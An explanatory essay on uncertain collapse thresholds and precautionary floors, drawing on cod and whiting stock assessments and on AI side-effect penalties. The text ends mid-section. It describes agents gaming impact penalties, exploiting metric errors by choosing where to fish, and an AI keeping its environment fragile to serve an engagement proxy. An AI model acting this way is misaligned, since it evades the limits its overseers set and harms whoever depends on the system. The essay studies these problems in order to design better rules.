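# Uncertain collapse thresholds and better-informed optimizers

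## Collapse thresholds, metrics and buffers

A collapse threshold is the level below which a system fails abruptly and recovers slowly or never. Fish stocks may have one, and so may banks, whose creditors can rush to withdraw their money once capital runs low. Rule-makers rarely know exactly where the threshold is, so they estimate it, add a margin, and forbid anyone to deplete the system below that total. This limit is less reliable when whoever draws on the system knows its true threshold or state better than the rule-makers do and gains by taking as much as possible.

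Such estimates can change a lot, as they did for northern cod, the stock off Newfoundland and Labrador. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, the stock collapsed in the early 1990s, and the government closed the commercial fishery in 1992. Canadian policy gives each stock a "limit reference point", below which the stock is suffering serious harm. In October 2023 government scientists extended their model of the cod back from 1983 to 1954 and revised the limit. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024), estimates of the stock since 1983 stayed largely the same, but the old limit was roughly 40% higher than the new one. The cod had been above the new limit, and so out of the "critical zone", since 2016. The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, and in June 2026 it raised the permitted catch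 from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026).

The campaign group Oceana Canada objected in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) that the stock's classification had changed more than the stock itself. Government scientists partly agree. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), they estimate the stock at 2.3 times the limit (95% interval 1.4 to 3.7), but acknowledge that its apparent status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in the amount of fish would justify. Still, their latest model estimates that the spawning stock (the weight of mature fish) grew by about a fifth during 2025, from 449,000 to 542,000 tonnes, so part of the improvement reflects an increase in fish.

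### A stock of 100 units

In a simplified version of the cod problem, a stock starts at 100 units, and an agent, which could be a fleet, a firm or an AI system, gains from every unit it draws. The size of the stock is the *state*, x. The rule-maker doesn't know the true collapse threshold, θ, but has an *estimated threshold* of 40, with a standard error σ of 10. It judges the state by a measurement called the *metric*, which may be wrong. For cod, the metric is a statistical model that combines trawl surveys, catch records and other data.

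The rule-maker also has to choose how much risk to accept. The *tolerance*, δ, is the accepted probability that the rule fails to protect the system, here 5%. If errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution, there is a 5% chance that the true threshold lies more than 1.645 standard errors above the estimate. So the rule-maker adds a *margin* of 16.45 units and gets the *floor*, the level below which the agent must not take the stock:

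40 + 1.645 × 10 = 56.45

The agent may draw at most 43.55 units. Five per cent is a fairly strict choice. The review behind Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) gave a 29% probability that the cod stock was below the new limit in 2021.

The margin is a number in the rule, while the *buffer* is the distance remaining between the state and the true threshold, θ. The buffer can't be calculated from the rule alone because it depends on the unknown value of θ. Suppose the agent stops exactly at 56.45. The buffer is 26.45 units if θ is 30 and 6.45 units if θ is 50. If θ is 60, the stock crossed the threshold while the agent was still fully complying with the rule.

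A rule to prevent collapse can rely on either the rule-maker's estimate or the agent's. A *fixed-floor rule* sets the floor at 56.45 whatever the agent believes. An *own-belief rule* requires the agent to keep the probability of collapse below 5% by its own estimate. An agent with exactly the rule-maker's information would stop at the same place under either rule. The stopping points differ for a *better-informed agent*, one whose estimate of the threshold or the state is more precise than the estimate behind the rule.

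### Why a stock may not grow back

Ordinarily a fish population grows fastest, per head, when it is small, which is why managers expect a depleted stock to recover once fishing stops. An Allee effect (fisheries scientists also say "depensation") is the reverse: below some size, growth per head falls as the population shrinks, and it can turn negative. A simple growth law with this property, taking θ to be exactly 40 for the moment, is

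yearly growth = 0.2 · x · (1 − x/100) · (x/40 − 1)

The last factor changes sign at 40. A stock of 42 gains about 0.24 units in its first year and a stock of 38 loses about 0.24, a difference a surveyor would hardly notice. Without fishing, the larger stock climbs back towards 100 and the smaller one dwindles to nothing. The level the stock is heading towards changes abruptly at the threshold, but the fall itself can take years, or happen quickly if fishing continues. Closing the fishery at 38 would not save the stock unless someone also restocked it to above 40.

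There is some dispute over whether real cod behave like this. Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022), in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, note that cod stocks off Newfoundland had not recovered after 30 years of much lighter fishing, and report strong evidence of an Allee effect. Kuparinen and Hutchings (2014), in *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect*, offer a mechanism in which a higher adult death rate at low numbers can reverse the normal rebound. *Tipping point realized in cod fishery* argues that overfishing and climate change together have pushed western Baltic cod into a stable, unfavourable state.

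In *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, Regular (2025) found no sign of an Allee effect, even at the lowest stock sizes on record, and concluded that the stock has probably not yet been small enough to show one. That may be right, but the data would look the same if northern cod had no such threshold. Either way, Regular wants the official limit set well above any zone where an Allee effect might begin, which makes it closer to a floor than to an estimate of θ.

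Models of quite different things have the same shape. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes human capacity to adapt, in a world with AI assistance, as having two stable levels, one high and one at zero, with an unstable threshold between them. Below the threshold, capacity falls towards zero even though the high level still exists. In this model, the threshold follows from an assumed law of how capability grows.

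### Penalties on side effects

Alignment researchers came to this from a different worry, that agents would break things their designers forgot to mention. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box, and so knocks over a vase in its path. A designer can penalize broken vases, but can't list every object that might matter. They suggest a general penalty on changing the environment, or a limited "budget" of impact. But change is hard to define. If the penalty measures distance from the initial state, the agent has a reason to resist every change, including those that people make. If the penalty instead measures distance from what would happen if the robot stopped acting, the result depends on what the robot was doing, since stopping while holding a heavy box could mean dropping it.

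Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the problem into two choices: a baseline state s′, with which to compare the actual state s, and a measure d of the deviation between them. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β · d(s; s′)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. They preferred a penalty to a hard constraint because some tasks require irreversible acts. An agent under an absolute duty to keep its starting state reachable could never make an omelette.

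Bad choices of baseline produced strange incentives in their small simulated worlds. With the starting state as baseline, an agent in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant takes a dish off the belt so that a customer can't eat it. With total inaction as baseline, an agent collects its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The researchers settled on comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and on measuring *relative reachability*, the average loss, over all possible states, in the agent's ability to reach them. Attainable utility preservation (Turner and colleagues) generalizes the idea by penalizing any change, up or down, in how well the agent could do on a set of other reward functions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that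 side effects matter because people may want something else from the same environment afterwards.

We can apply relative reachability to the stock of 100 units, keeping θ at 40, counting sizes in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and ignoring discounting. From 41, the agent can still reach every size, since fishing lowers the stock and waiting lets it regrow, so the penalty for having drawn 59 units is zero. From 39, the agent can no longer reach the 61 sizes from 40 to 100, and the penalty jumps to 61/101, or about 0.60. Discounting softens the jump because it also penalizes the agent for the years that regrowth would take. But if the penalty applies only to collapse, an agent that gains from every unit has a reason to fish down to 41 and stop there, and it can do so without penalty.

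Delayed damage makes the problem worse, because a step-by-step comparison can miss it. Once an agent has dropped a vase from a high building, the vase will break whether or not the agent does anything more. A stock at 39 is in much the same position. The usual fix is to simulate the future from both states, but Krakovna and colleagues show that this can still leave the agent with no incentive to undo a delayed harm it has set in motion. They recommend comparing with inaction from the beginning of the task.

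Some theorists argue that a system near its breaking point can be useful to an optimizer. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) uses game theory to argue that an AI system optimizing a proxy such as user engagement could do best by keeping its environment fragile within a controllable range, even without hostility.

An obvious fix is to require a buffer, so that the agent has to stop at a floor some way above the threshold. Fisheries managers and bank regulators already do roughly this, though applying it to AI agents is reasoning by analogy. A rule-maker can penalize a collapse after it happens without knowing θ, but has to estimate θ in advance to set a floor, and the floor is only as good as that estimate.

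The work on impact measures described above is now history, and most of its experiments took place in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms on a grid. Recent papers mostly borrow from it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) shifts the concern with preserving options to human power. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that attainable utility preservation offered no principled way to set the penalty's weight, and adapt it into a check that overseers apply to an agent's proposed actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers studying language-model agents have mostly asked about side effects at evaluation time. One such evaluation, *HarvestBench* (2026), tests whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals when the task objectives never mention the harm.

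### Two errors, and two reasons for a margin

A floor can fail because the rule-maker is wrong about where the threshold lies, which is the kind of error the σ of 10 describes. This error is large for northern cod. Regular compared two ways of setting the limit across models with different assumptions about natural deaths. The limit based on the stock size that gives the largest sustainable catch varied by about 260,000 tonnes, which is more than the entire limit of about 238,000 tonnes implied by the 2026 assessment. The limit based on the number of young fish varied by 48,000 tonnes. Regular recommended this steadier method, but the department uses the one based on sustainable catch.

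A floor can also fail because the rule-maker misjudges the size of the stock. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) put the 2022 spawning stock at 541,000 tonnes, with a 95% interval from 433,000 to 677,000. One year later the department put the 2022 stock at 284,000 tonnes, with an interval from 198,000 to 410,000, which doesn't overlap the first. Fishers had been returning fewer tags than scientists expected from the catches, and the scientists, unable to explain the shortfall, dropped the tagging data from 2020 onwards. In the 2025 assessment, the department had warned of an error in the opposite direction, saying that its model was probably underestimating the stock.

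Nothing in these assessments suggests that anyone exploited the discrepancy, but a fleet that knew the lower figure could have legally filled a quota based on the higher one. In the example with 100 units, suppose θ is exactly 40 and the metric reads 20 units too high. When the metric shows 56.45, the stock is at 36.45 and already collapsing. The margin of 16.45 accounts only for uncertainty about the threshold, not for error in the metric. An agent can learn the threshold but can't choose it, because it is one number for the whole stock. A metric, however, may be accurate in one bay and badly wrong in the next, so an agent that can choose where to fish can exploit the difference.

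Official figures often combine the stock estimate and the limit into one number. Canada reports cod status as the ratio of stock to limit. For 2021, that ratio was 1.16 in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's October 2023 review and 1.80 in its 2025 assessment. The ratio alone doesn't show how much of the change came from the stock estimate and how much from the limit.

Margins also protect against bad years, so even a rule-maker who knew both θ and x perfectly would want one. Natural mortality among northern cod rose from below 0.4 in the early 1990s to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. If these are instantaneous yearly rates, natural causes went from killing fewer than a third of the fish in a year to killing more than nine in ten, even without fishing. No plausible margin would have absorbed that, but a margin can absorb smaller shocks. If θ is 40, a bad year that removes 17 units from a stock of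 56.45 pushes it below the threshold, and a somewhat higher floor would have prevented that.

An agent that learns the exact collapse threshold no longer needs a margin for error about it, but it still needs a margin for shocks, because the weather is as bad as before. If the rule-maker publishes only the floor, the agent can't tell how much of the gap between the floor and the threshold the rule-maker intended for bad years.

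## How a buffer is calculated from an uncertain threshold

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches in the Northeast Atlantic, publishes its limits, its floors and the formula that connects them. Its limit level, Blim, is the stock size below which there is a high risk that too few young fish will join the stock. Blim plays the part of the estimated threshold, although a stock below it may well recover. The precautionary level, Bpa, plays the part of the floor. Crossing Bpa doesn't close a fishery, but for most stocks it is the point at which ICES starts to advise a lower rate of fishing. The formula is

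Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645 × σ)

To derive it, suppose that scientists estimate the stock at B̂ and that the true stock B differs from the estimate by some random percentage. More exactly, suppose that ln B follows a normal distribution with mean ln B̂ and standard deviation σ, which is called a lognormal error. With σ = 0.20, the true stock is within about 20% of the estimate roughly two times in three. The probability that the true stock is below the limit is then

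P(B < Blim) = Φ((ln Blim − ln B̂) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this probability to be 5%, the expression in brackets has to equal −1.645, so ln B̂ = ln Blim + 1.645σ. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the formula, and Bpa is the estimate at which the risk is exactly 5%.

The number 1.645 comes from the same 5% tolerance as in the example with the stock of 100 units, but σ now describes an error in the state rather than in the threshold. The lognormal form also makes the margin proportional to the limit.

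### Two kinds of whiting

The limit in ICES's *Whiting (Merlangius merlangus) in divisions 7.b–c and 7.e–k* (2025), which covers the southern Celtic Seas and the western English Channel, is 36,571 tonnes. With σ = 0.20, the multiplier is exp(0.329), or 1.39, which puts the floor at 50,818 tonnes and the margin at 14,247 tonnes. ICES describes the 0.20 as a "default setting", so it isn't a measurement of the uncertainty for this stock. The 95% intervals in the assessment imply a σ of about 0.18 for the 2024 stock and 0.23 for the 2025 stock, so the default seems reasonable, though a σ of 0.23 would raise the floor to about 53,000 tonnes.

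The margin gave whiting little protection. By the current assessment, the stock shrank from 61,580 tonnes in 2015 to 47,883 in 2016 and 32,555 in 2017, falling from well above today's floor to below today's limit in two years. From 2017 to 2019 boats caught much less than the maximum ICES advised (7,559 tonnes against 15,841 in 2019), but the stock kept shrinking, with few young fish joining it. ICES now forecasts 11,182 tonnes for 2026, less than a third of the limit, and expects the stock to stay below the limit in 2027 even if nobody catches any.

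ICES also notes that the whiting assessment tends to overestimate the stock. The formula can't correct for this, because it treats errors in either direction as equally likely. Suppose an assessment always runs 20% too high, with the same random error on top. When the estimate is exactly at the floor, the true stock then has a 23% chance of being below the limit, instead of 5%.

The blue whiting stock is far larger. ICES's *Blue whiting (Micromesistius poutassou) in subareas 1–9, 12, and 14* (2025) gives a limit of 1.5 million tonnes and a σ of 0.246, so the multiplier is 1.499 and the floor is 2.25 million tonnes after rounding. In 2025 ICES revised its stock estimate sharply downwards, after a survey indicated a 34% fall in total abundance. The stock was still above the floor, with about 3.6 million tonnes forecast for 2026.

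Catches of blue whiting have exceeded the level set by the agreed strategy every year since 2018, because the countries involved set their own quotas, which together exceed that level. For 2025, ICES expected a catch of 1.75 million tonnes against advice of 1.45 million. ICES had found the strategy precautionary in simulations that did not include a persistent overshoot, which σ does not account for either. It now warns that the risk of falling below the limit may be higher than those simulations indicated.

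### What σ leaves out

The glossary in *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)* (Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues, 2022) defines Bpa as a margin for uncertainty in ICES's stock estimates and Blim as a "deterministic" limit, meaning that the formula treats it as if scientists knew it exactly.

The whiting limit is the lowest stock size from which scientists have seen the stock recover, which it did after 2008. The current assessment puts the 2008 stock at 35,313 tonnes, with a 95% interval from 31,609 to 39,450, so even that past stock size is uncertain by about 10% either way. A bigger doubt is whether a recovery in the conditions of 2008 is good evidence of the stock size at which recruitment would fail today.

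In a chapter of the same workshop report, Mikael van Deurs describes a study of the limits for 51 stocks of small pelagic fish, such as herring. Some methods set the limit at the smallest stock that still produced a large number of young. Others fit a "hockey stick", a line on which the number of young rises with stock size and then goes flat, and place the limit at the bend. The estimated limits were considerably uncertain and changed with the length of the data series and with whether the stock had been growing or shrinking. For the four stocks examined most closely, the choice of method affected the estimates more than any other factor. Even two ways of locating the bend in the same hockey stick sometimes gave very different limits.

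Van Deurs proposes a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in the limit. Scientists would draw pairs of stock size and recruitment at random from the historical record, with replacement, and recalculate the limit from each new sample. Repeating this a thousand times would give a spread of possible limits, which ICES could publish next to the central estimate.

Once there is a σ for the limit, adding it to the formula is easy. If the two errors are independent, the variances add:

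σ_total = √(σ_state² + σ_limit²)

For whiting, σ_state = 0.20 and an illustrative σ_limit = 0.30 give a total of 0.36, which raises the floor from 50,818 to about 66,000 tonnes and more than doubles the margin. With that total, a stock estimated at the present floor would have an 18% chance of being below the true limit. Treating the two errors as independent may be too pessimistic, because scientists usually estimate both the stock and the limit from one model. If that model makes every year's stock 10% too large, it makes the limit too large as well, so part of the error cancels.

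The official procedure has been slow to change. Albertsen and colleagues found that around half the limits they analysed were below 10% of the unfished stock. They suggested setting the limit as a plausible fraction of the unfished stock wherever the data show no clear bend, which about two thirds of the well-studied stocks would have needed. Lordan, Orio and colleagues (*Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF2)*, 2022) recorded no consensus for the change at the follow-up meeting. One objection was that people have fished European waters for so long that nobody knows how large an unfished stock of North Sea cod would be. They also noted that Allee effects might matter more than scientists had thought.

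Jacobsen, Aristegui-Ezquibela and colleagues took up that point in a third workshop, *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points*, and recommended that the limit always be above the Allee threshold, if one exists and scientists can estimate it. The ICES (2022) guidelines for these calculations sort stocks into types, each with its own way of finding the limit. Deciding which type a stock belongs to is currently partly a matter of judgement, and the workshop asked for numerical criteria. The 2025 advice for both kinds of whiting still treated the limit as exact in the formula.

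ICES may also be failing to meet its own 5% standard. Besides Bpa, it sets a maximum fishing rate meant to keep the long-run risk of falling below the limit to 5% or less. For most well-studied stocks, it finds this rate with a simulation program called EQSIM. *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary* (Winker, Cardinale and colleagues, 2025) compared EQSIM with a simulation that also includes the delay between collecting data and setting quotas. Fishing at the EQSIM rate exceeded the 5% tolerance for three of four stocks. Four stocks is a small sample, and Winker and Cardinale are hardly neutral, since they chaired the first of the workshops above, whose recommendations met resistance at the second. But the delay EQSIM leaves out is real, because next year's quota is based on last year's data.

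### Other ways to set the margin

ICES's formula is an example of a *chance constraint*, a requirement that something hold with at least a stated probability. In general form, the rule-maker looks for the lowest floor f such that

P(θ > f) ≤ δ

The multiplier 1.645 comes from assuming that the error is normally distributed (or lognormally, if the calculation is done in logs), which the definition does not require. Rule-makers seldom have enough data to check this assumption far from the centre of the distribution.

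For the stock of 100 units, with an estimated threshold of 40 and σ = 10, the floor depends strongly on the shape of the distribution. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has much heavier tails than the normal. When scaled to the same standard deviation, it gives a lower floor than the normal at a 5% tolerance, because more of its probability is close to the centre, but a far higher floor at a 0.1% tolerance.

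| How the rule-maker sets the floor | Floor | What it assumes about large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal error, 5% tolerance | 56.5 | They become rare very quickly |
| Student's t error, 5% tolerance | 53.6 | They become rare slowly |
| Normal error, 0.1% tolerance | 70.9 | They become rare very quickly |
| Student's t error, 0.1% tolerance | 99.0 | They become rare slowly |
| Any error with σ = 10, 5% tolerance | 83.6 | Only that σ is correct |
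| Worst case, threshold at most 60 | 60.0 | None beyond 20 units |

A rule-maker who doesn't want to assume a shape for the distribution can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. The probability of an error larger than k standard errors is at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this bound to 5% gives k = √19, or 4.36, and a floor of 83.6. The agent may then draw only 16 units instead of 43, a large reduction, because the rule-maker hasn't assumed a shape for the tails. The floor is still wrong if σ is wrong.

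A rule-maker can set a *worst-case bound* without using probabilities. They choose a range they believe contains the threshold, say 20 to 60, and put the floor at the safe end, 60. This protects the system unless the threshold is above 60. The method works well if there is good evidence for the range. For example, if a fish stock has recovered from a size of 60, its threshold was below 60 at the time. The whiting limit is based on this reasoning, which fails if conditions have since changed. If experts only feel that the threshold couldn't be above 60, the bound looks like a guarantee but is still a guess about how high the threshold could be.

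Earth system scientists do something similar with *planetary boundaries*, nine proposed limits on human pressure on the planet. They estimate a zone in which serious damage becomes more likely, traditionally called the zone of uncertainty, and put the boundary at its safe end. In the 2023 revision, *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, Richardson and colleagues keep the boundary for carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million, with a zone that extends to 450. The concentration in 2022 was 417, about two thirds of the way through the zone. The scientists don't attach a probability such as 5% to the safe end, so nobody can say how much risk remains at 350, or whether it matches the risk at the boundaries for fresh water or nitrogen. Leaving out the probability avoids the false precision of a 5% calculated from a default σ, but it makes it harder to tell whether new evidence should move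 the boundary.

All these methods could give the same floor. For example, the normal chance constraint and a worst-case bound with a range of ±16.45 both give 56.45. The methods differ in what would count as a mistake. A threshold of 58 would refute the worst-case bound but is consistent with the 5% rule, which allows for failure one time in twenty. None of these calculations takes into account whether the agent knows more than the rule-maker, a problem that requires a different kind of limit.

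### When the calculation itself is wrong

A natural response to heavy tails is to choose a much smaller tolerance. With a normal error, a rule-maker can cut the calculated risk from 5% to one in a million by raising the floor from 56.45 to 87.5. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give a reason to distrust the second figure in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about very small calculated risks of catastrophe, such as those from particle colliders. A calculation gives the probability of disaster X only on the condition that the argument behind it, A, is sound. The full probability is

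P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the fisheries model is badly wrong, and a 30% chance of collapse if it is. If the model's calculated risk is 5%, the total risk is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 7.5%. If the calculated risk is one in a million, the total is still about 3%, almost all of it from the second term, which the model's calculation doesn't include.

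Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation, and even a very small σ doesn't account for any of these. For a fish stock, the theory might be wrong about whether a sharp threshold exists, the model might wrongly assume that natural deaths stay constant, and the calculation might contain a programming error.

A larger margin still helps under their argument. A stock kept at 87.5 is safer than one at 56.45 under most of the ways the model could be wrong, so the 30% would come down too. But we can't claim to know that the risk is one in a million. The argument matters less when the calculated risk is already large, so it weakens safety cases for rare disasters more than it weakens an ordinary 5% rule.

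For example, Canadian scientists nearly halved the estimate of the 2022 northern cod stock within a year. The interval around their first figure implies a σ of about 0.11. If the later figure is correct, the earlier model gave a stock that small a probability of less than one in 100 million. If we also allow for error in the later figure, and treat the two errors as independent, the probability of so large a gap is still only about 1 in 650. A flaw in one of the models is a much more plausible explanation.

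### Northeast Arctic cod

Barents Sea cod, which Norway and Russia share, has a much wider margin than whiting. JRN-AFWG's *Advice on fishing opportunities for Northeast Arctic cod in 2025* gives a limit of 220,000 tonnes and a floor of 460,000, more than twice as high. (JRN-AFWG is a working group of Norwegian and Russian scientists that took over the advice after ICES suspended Russia in 2022, and it follows methods agreed at ICES.) The group defines the floor as the level at which the stock has a more than 90% probability of being above the limit. If we read that as a 10% tolerance with a lognormal error, σ is about 0.58, nearly three times the whiting default.

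The stock still fell through much of this margin. Recruitment had been below average since the 2014 year class, and scientists had overestimated the stock, particularly before they revised their model in 2021. The management plan also limits any change in the quota to 20% a year while the stock is above the floor, to spare the industry sudden changes. The quota fell by exactly 20% a year, from 885,600 tonnes in 2021 to 708,480, then 566,784, then 453,427 in 2024. The stock was declining too, and JRN-AFWG says that the limit kept fishing pressure well above its target for several years. The limit stopped applying only when the spawning stock had dropped below the floor, to an estimated 450,572 tonnes for 2025, and the advised catch then fell by 31% in one step.

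From 2021 to 2024 the two governments set quotas equal to the advice. For 2025 the advice was 311,587 tonnes and they set 340,000, about 9% more. The advice, the limit and the floor were all public, so the governments needed no private knowledge to exceed the advice. Howell, Aune and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2025*, warned that further fishing above the advice would increase the risk of the stock falling below its limit.

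In the 2025 advice, the forecast for the 2026 spawning stock was 410,740 tonnes. In the advice issued a year later, JRN-AFWG's *Northeast Arctic cod (ICES subareas 1 and 2)*, it was 325,486 tonnes, about 85,000 lower. Howell and colleagues attribute the worse outlook both to the extra quota and to new data on the weight and maturity of the fish. In the 2025 advice's catch scenarios, each extra tonne caught in 2025 lowers the 2026 spawning stock by about three quarters of a tonne, so the additional 28,413 tonnes of quota would account for some 21,000 tonnes of the drop. On this rough estimate, the politicians' decision explains about a quarter of the drop, and changes in what scientists believed about the stock explain most of the rest.

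At 325,486 tonnes, the stock had less than half its margin left. If scientists had set σ for this cod at the whiting default of 0.20, the floor would have been about 306,000 tonnes, and the same stock would have counted as safe.

The cod quota for 2026 was cut by 16% to 285,000 tonnes, which exceeded the advised 269,440 tonnes by a smaller margin than the year before. Norway's fisheries minister, Marianne Sivertsen Næss, said in the Norwegian government's *Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Agreement for 2026* that this level would help to rebuild the stock. JRN-AFWG (2026) estimated a slightly larger stock after revising its model, and expected some growth as a moderate number of young fish joined the stock, but very few after them. It still called the cod's situation "extremely sensitive" and advised at most 312,667 tonnes for 2027. Norway and Russia then agreed on 325,000 tonnes, 4% above the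 advice, as reported in Interfax's *Россия и Норвегия на 14% увеличили квоту на вылов трески*.

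## How an agent can locate a threshold better than the metric does

The σ of 10 in the example is the rule-maker's uncertainty, and an agent with more data or better methods could have a smaller σ. A fishing fleet has data from every haul, while government scientists may get one survey a year. But data about a healthy system don't necessarily show where it would collapse, so the agent's advantage may be smaller than it looks.

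### Slower recovery

A system that is about to lose its stable state usually recovers more slowly from small shocks, which scientists call *critical slowing down*. Let y be the distance between a fish stock and its usual level. Roughly,

yearly change in y = −α · y + random shock

where α is the recovery rate. Measurements a year apart then have a correlation of φ = e^(−α), and the variance of y is proportional to 1/α. As α falls towards zero, each year looks more like the last (rising autocorrelation) and the swings get bigger (rising variance). Anyone with a long series of measurements can look for these signs, even without a model of the system.

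In the stock of 100 units, with θ at exactly 40 and no fishing, α is 0.3 and φ is 0.74. If a fleet starts taking 3 units every year, the stock settles at about 83, α drops to 0.08, φ rises to 0.93, and the variance roughly quadruples. These changes are a justified warning, because the stock can't replace more than 3.28 units a year at any size. If the fleet took 3.3 units every year, the stock would keep shrinking and eventually fall below 40. But the warning is about the yearly catch and doesn't show that the threshold is at 40. If the fleet took too much for a while but stopped fishing when the stock was at 45, the stock would still recover.

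An agent that knew the growth law could locate the threshold better than the metric does, because the recovery rate of even an unfished stock depends on the threshold far below it. For that stock, α equals 0.2 × (100/θ − 1), which is 0.3 if θ is 40 and 0.2 if θ is 50. But the agent would also need to know the growth coefficient, since a stock with θ at 40 and a coefficient of 0.133 instead of 0.2 would recover just as slowly as one with θ at 50. Even if the agent knew the coefficient, the two values of φ would be 0.74 and 0.82, and it would need about 300 yearly measurements to separate them by two standard errors. Even continuous measurement would take about 240 years, and the model of northern cod goes back only to 1954.

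Real systems are less convenient than this example. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, list four assumptions behind the standard method: the system is moving slowly towards a point where its stable state disappears, random shocks are small and simple, there is enough good data, and the pressure on the system follows a consistent trend. If any of these fails, the method can miss a collapse or give a false alarm, and it is often unclear how to check whether they hold. Du Plessis and colleagues also argue that nobody can measure the skill of a warning that has no time limit. A warning that "this stock is approaching collapse" can't turn out false unless it includes a deadline, such as ten years.

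*Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether anyone can yet anticipate large, irreversible changes in the climate from observations. Studies that try assume that the system is heading for one particular kind of tipping point, but it isn't clear that the collapses in climate simulations are of this kind, or even permanent. Ecologists rarely have the long, high-quality data they need, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), although this has improved over the past decade. The paper also cites a large meta-analysis that rarely detected threshold responses in real ecosystems. That could mean that sharp thresholds are uncommon, or that the data are too poor to show them.

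### Learned detectors

A neural network can look for subtler patterns than a rise in variance. In 2021, Bury and colleagues published a classifier trained on simulated systems approaching several standard types of tipping point, and later work builds on it. According to *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026), such classifiers can outperform the older statistics but do poorly on systems unlike those in their training data.

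Their own detector, TipPFN, was trained on about a million simulated examples from some 120,000 randomly generated systems. It can also use up to three other episodes from the same system, such as an earlier collapse, to assess the current one. It estimates a "relative distance to criticality", which falls from 1, when the pressure on the system is low, to 0, when the pressure reaches the level at which the stable state disappears. In the example, if the distance is set to 1 at zero catch, it is about 0.09 at a yearly catch of 3 units. A fleet that knew its own catch could then calculate the critical catch as 3/(1 − 0.09), or about 3.3 units, but a rule-maker with unreliable catch figures couldn't.

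Sevinchan and colleagues report that TipPFN gave earlier and more accurate warnings than competing methods across 14 systems, some simulated and some real. The real data included recordings of epileptic seizures and a power-grid blackout. TipPFN's developers ran the comparison themselves, and several of them work for a company, kausable. Still, it begins to address a complaint in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) that machine learning detects tipping points well in artificial data but has rarely been tested on real data.

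Learned detectors may also help where critical slowing down gives no warning, for example when a random shock pushes a stable system into collapse or when pressure rises too fast for the system to adjust. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) describes a network that predicts collapses of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north, when slow pressure, fast pressure and random shocks act together. Both its training and its predictions use simulated runs. An agent with such a detector would know more than a rule-maker without one only to the extent that the simulations resemble the real system.

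### A boundary that moves

Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026) tried a different approach to fast pressure in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, using a simple model of the same ocean circulation. In the model, the flow of fresh water into the Atlantic rises for 100 years, stays at its peak for a set period, and then declines over 200 years. The circulation survives if the peak lasts 300 years but collapses if it lasts 400. In both cases, the inflow stays below the level that would cause a collapse if it rose slowly.

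Ritchie and colleagues calculated which states of the ocean lead to recovery and which lead to collapse, given the fresh water still to come. They did this by running the model backwards from the boundary between the two outcomes at the end of the scenario. The boundary moves over time, and the warning signal is the distance between it and the ocean's present state.

They added random fluctuations and measured how well several signals separated runs that collapsed from runs that didn't. After 100 years, no signal did better than chance. The distance to the boundary and the saltiness of the northern Atlantic then became informative, and by year 400, when the fresh water was only starting to decline, both separated the runs almost perfectly. The recovery rate stayed near chance throughout. When set to catch at least 95% of collapses, it usually gave a false alarm in 80% or more of the safe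 runs.

Saltiness matched the distance signal only when Ritchie and colleagues varied the alarm level over time to best balance misses and false alarms. With one fixed level (0.034, or 3.4% salt), saltiness did much worse, while the distance signal worked about as well with a fixed alarm at zero as with the best moving level. This matters for floors because most are fixed levels of something easy to measure. Saltiness was a good metric in this model, and the measurements had no errors, but a fixed limit on it still poorly predicted which runs would collapse.

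Calculating the boundary requires knowing the system's dynamics, its present state and the future pressure on it, but not its history. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard for complex models and that future pressure is usually uncertain. That uncertainty is smaller for an agent that applies the pressure itself. Nobody chooses the flow of fresh water in the ocean model, but a fishing fleet plans its own catches, which a rule-maker has to guess.

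### When the data all come from the safe side

Better statistics can also make an agent confidently wrong. In *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming*, Boettiger, Mangel and Munch (2014) simulated 40 years of a fish stock with a carrying capacity of 8 units and a threshold at 5. They fitted several models to the resulting record, including the one that had generated it and the simpler Ricker model, which has no threshold.

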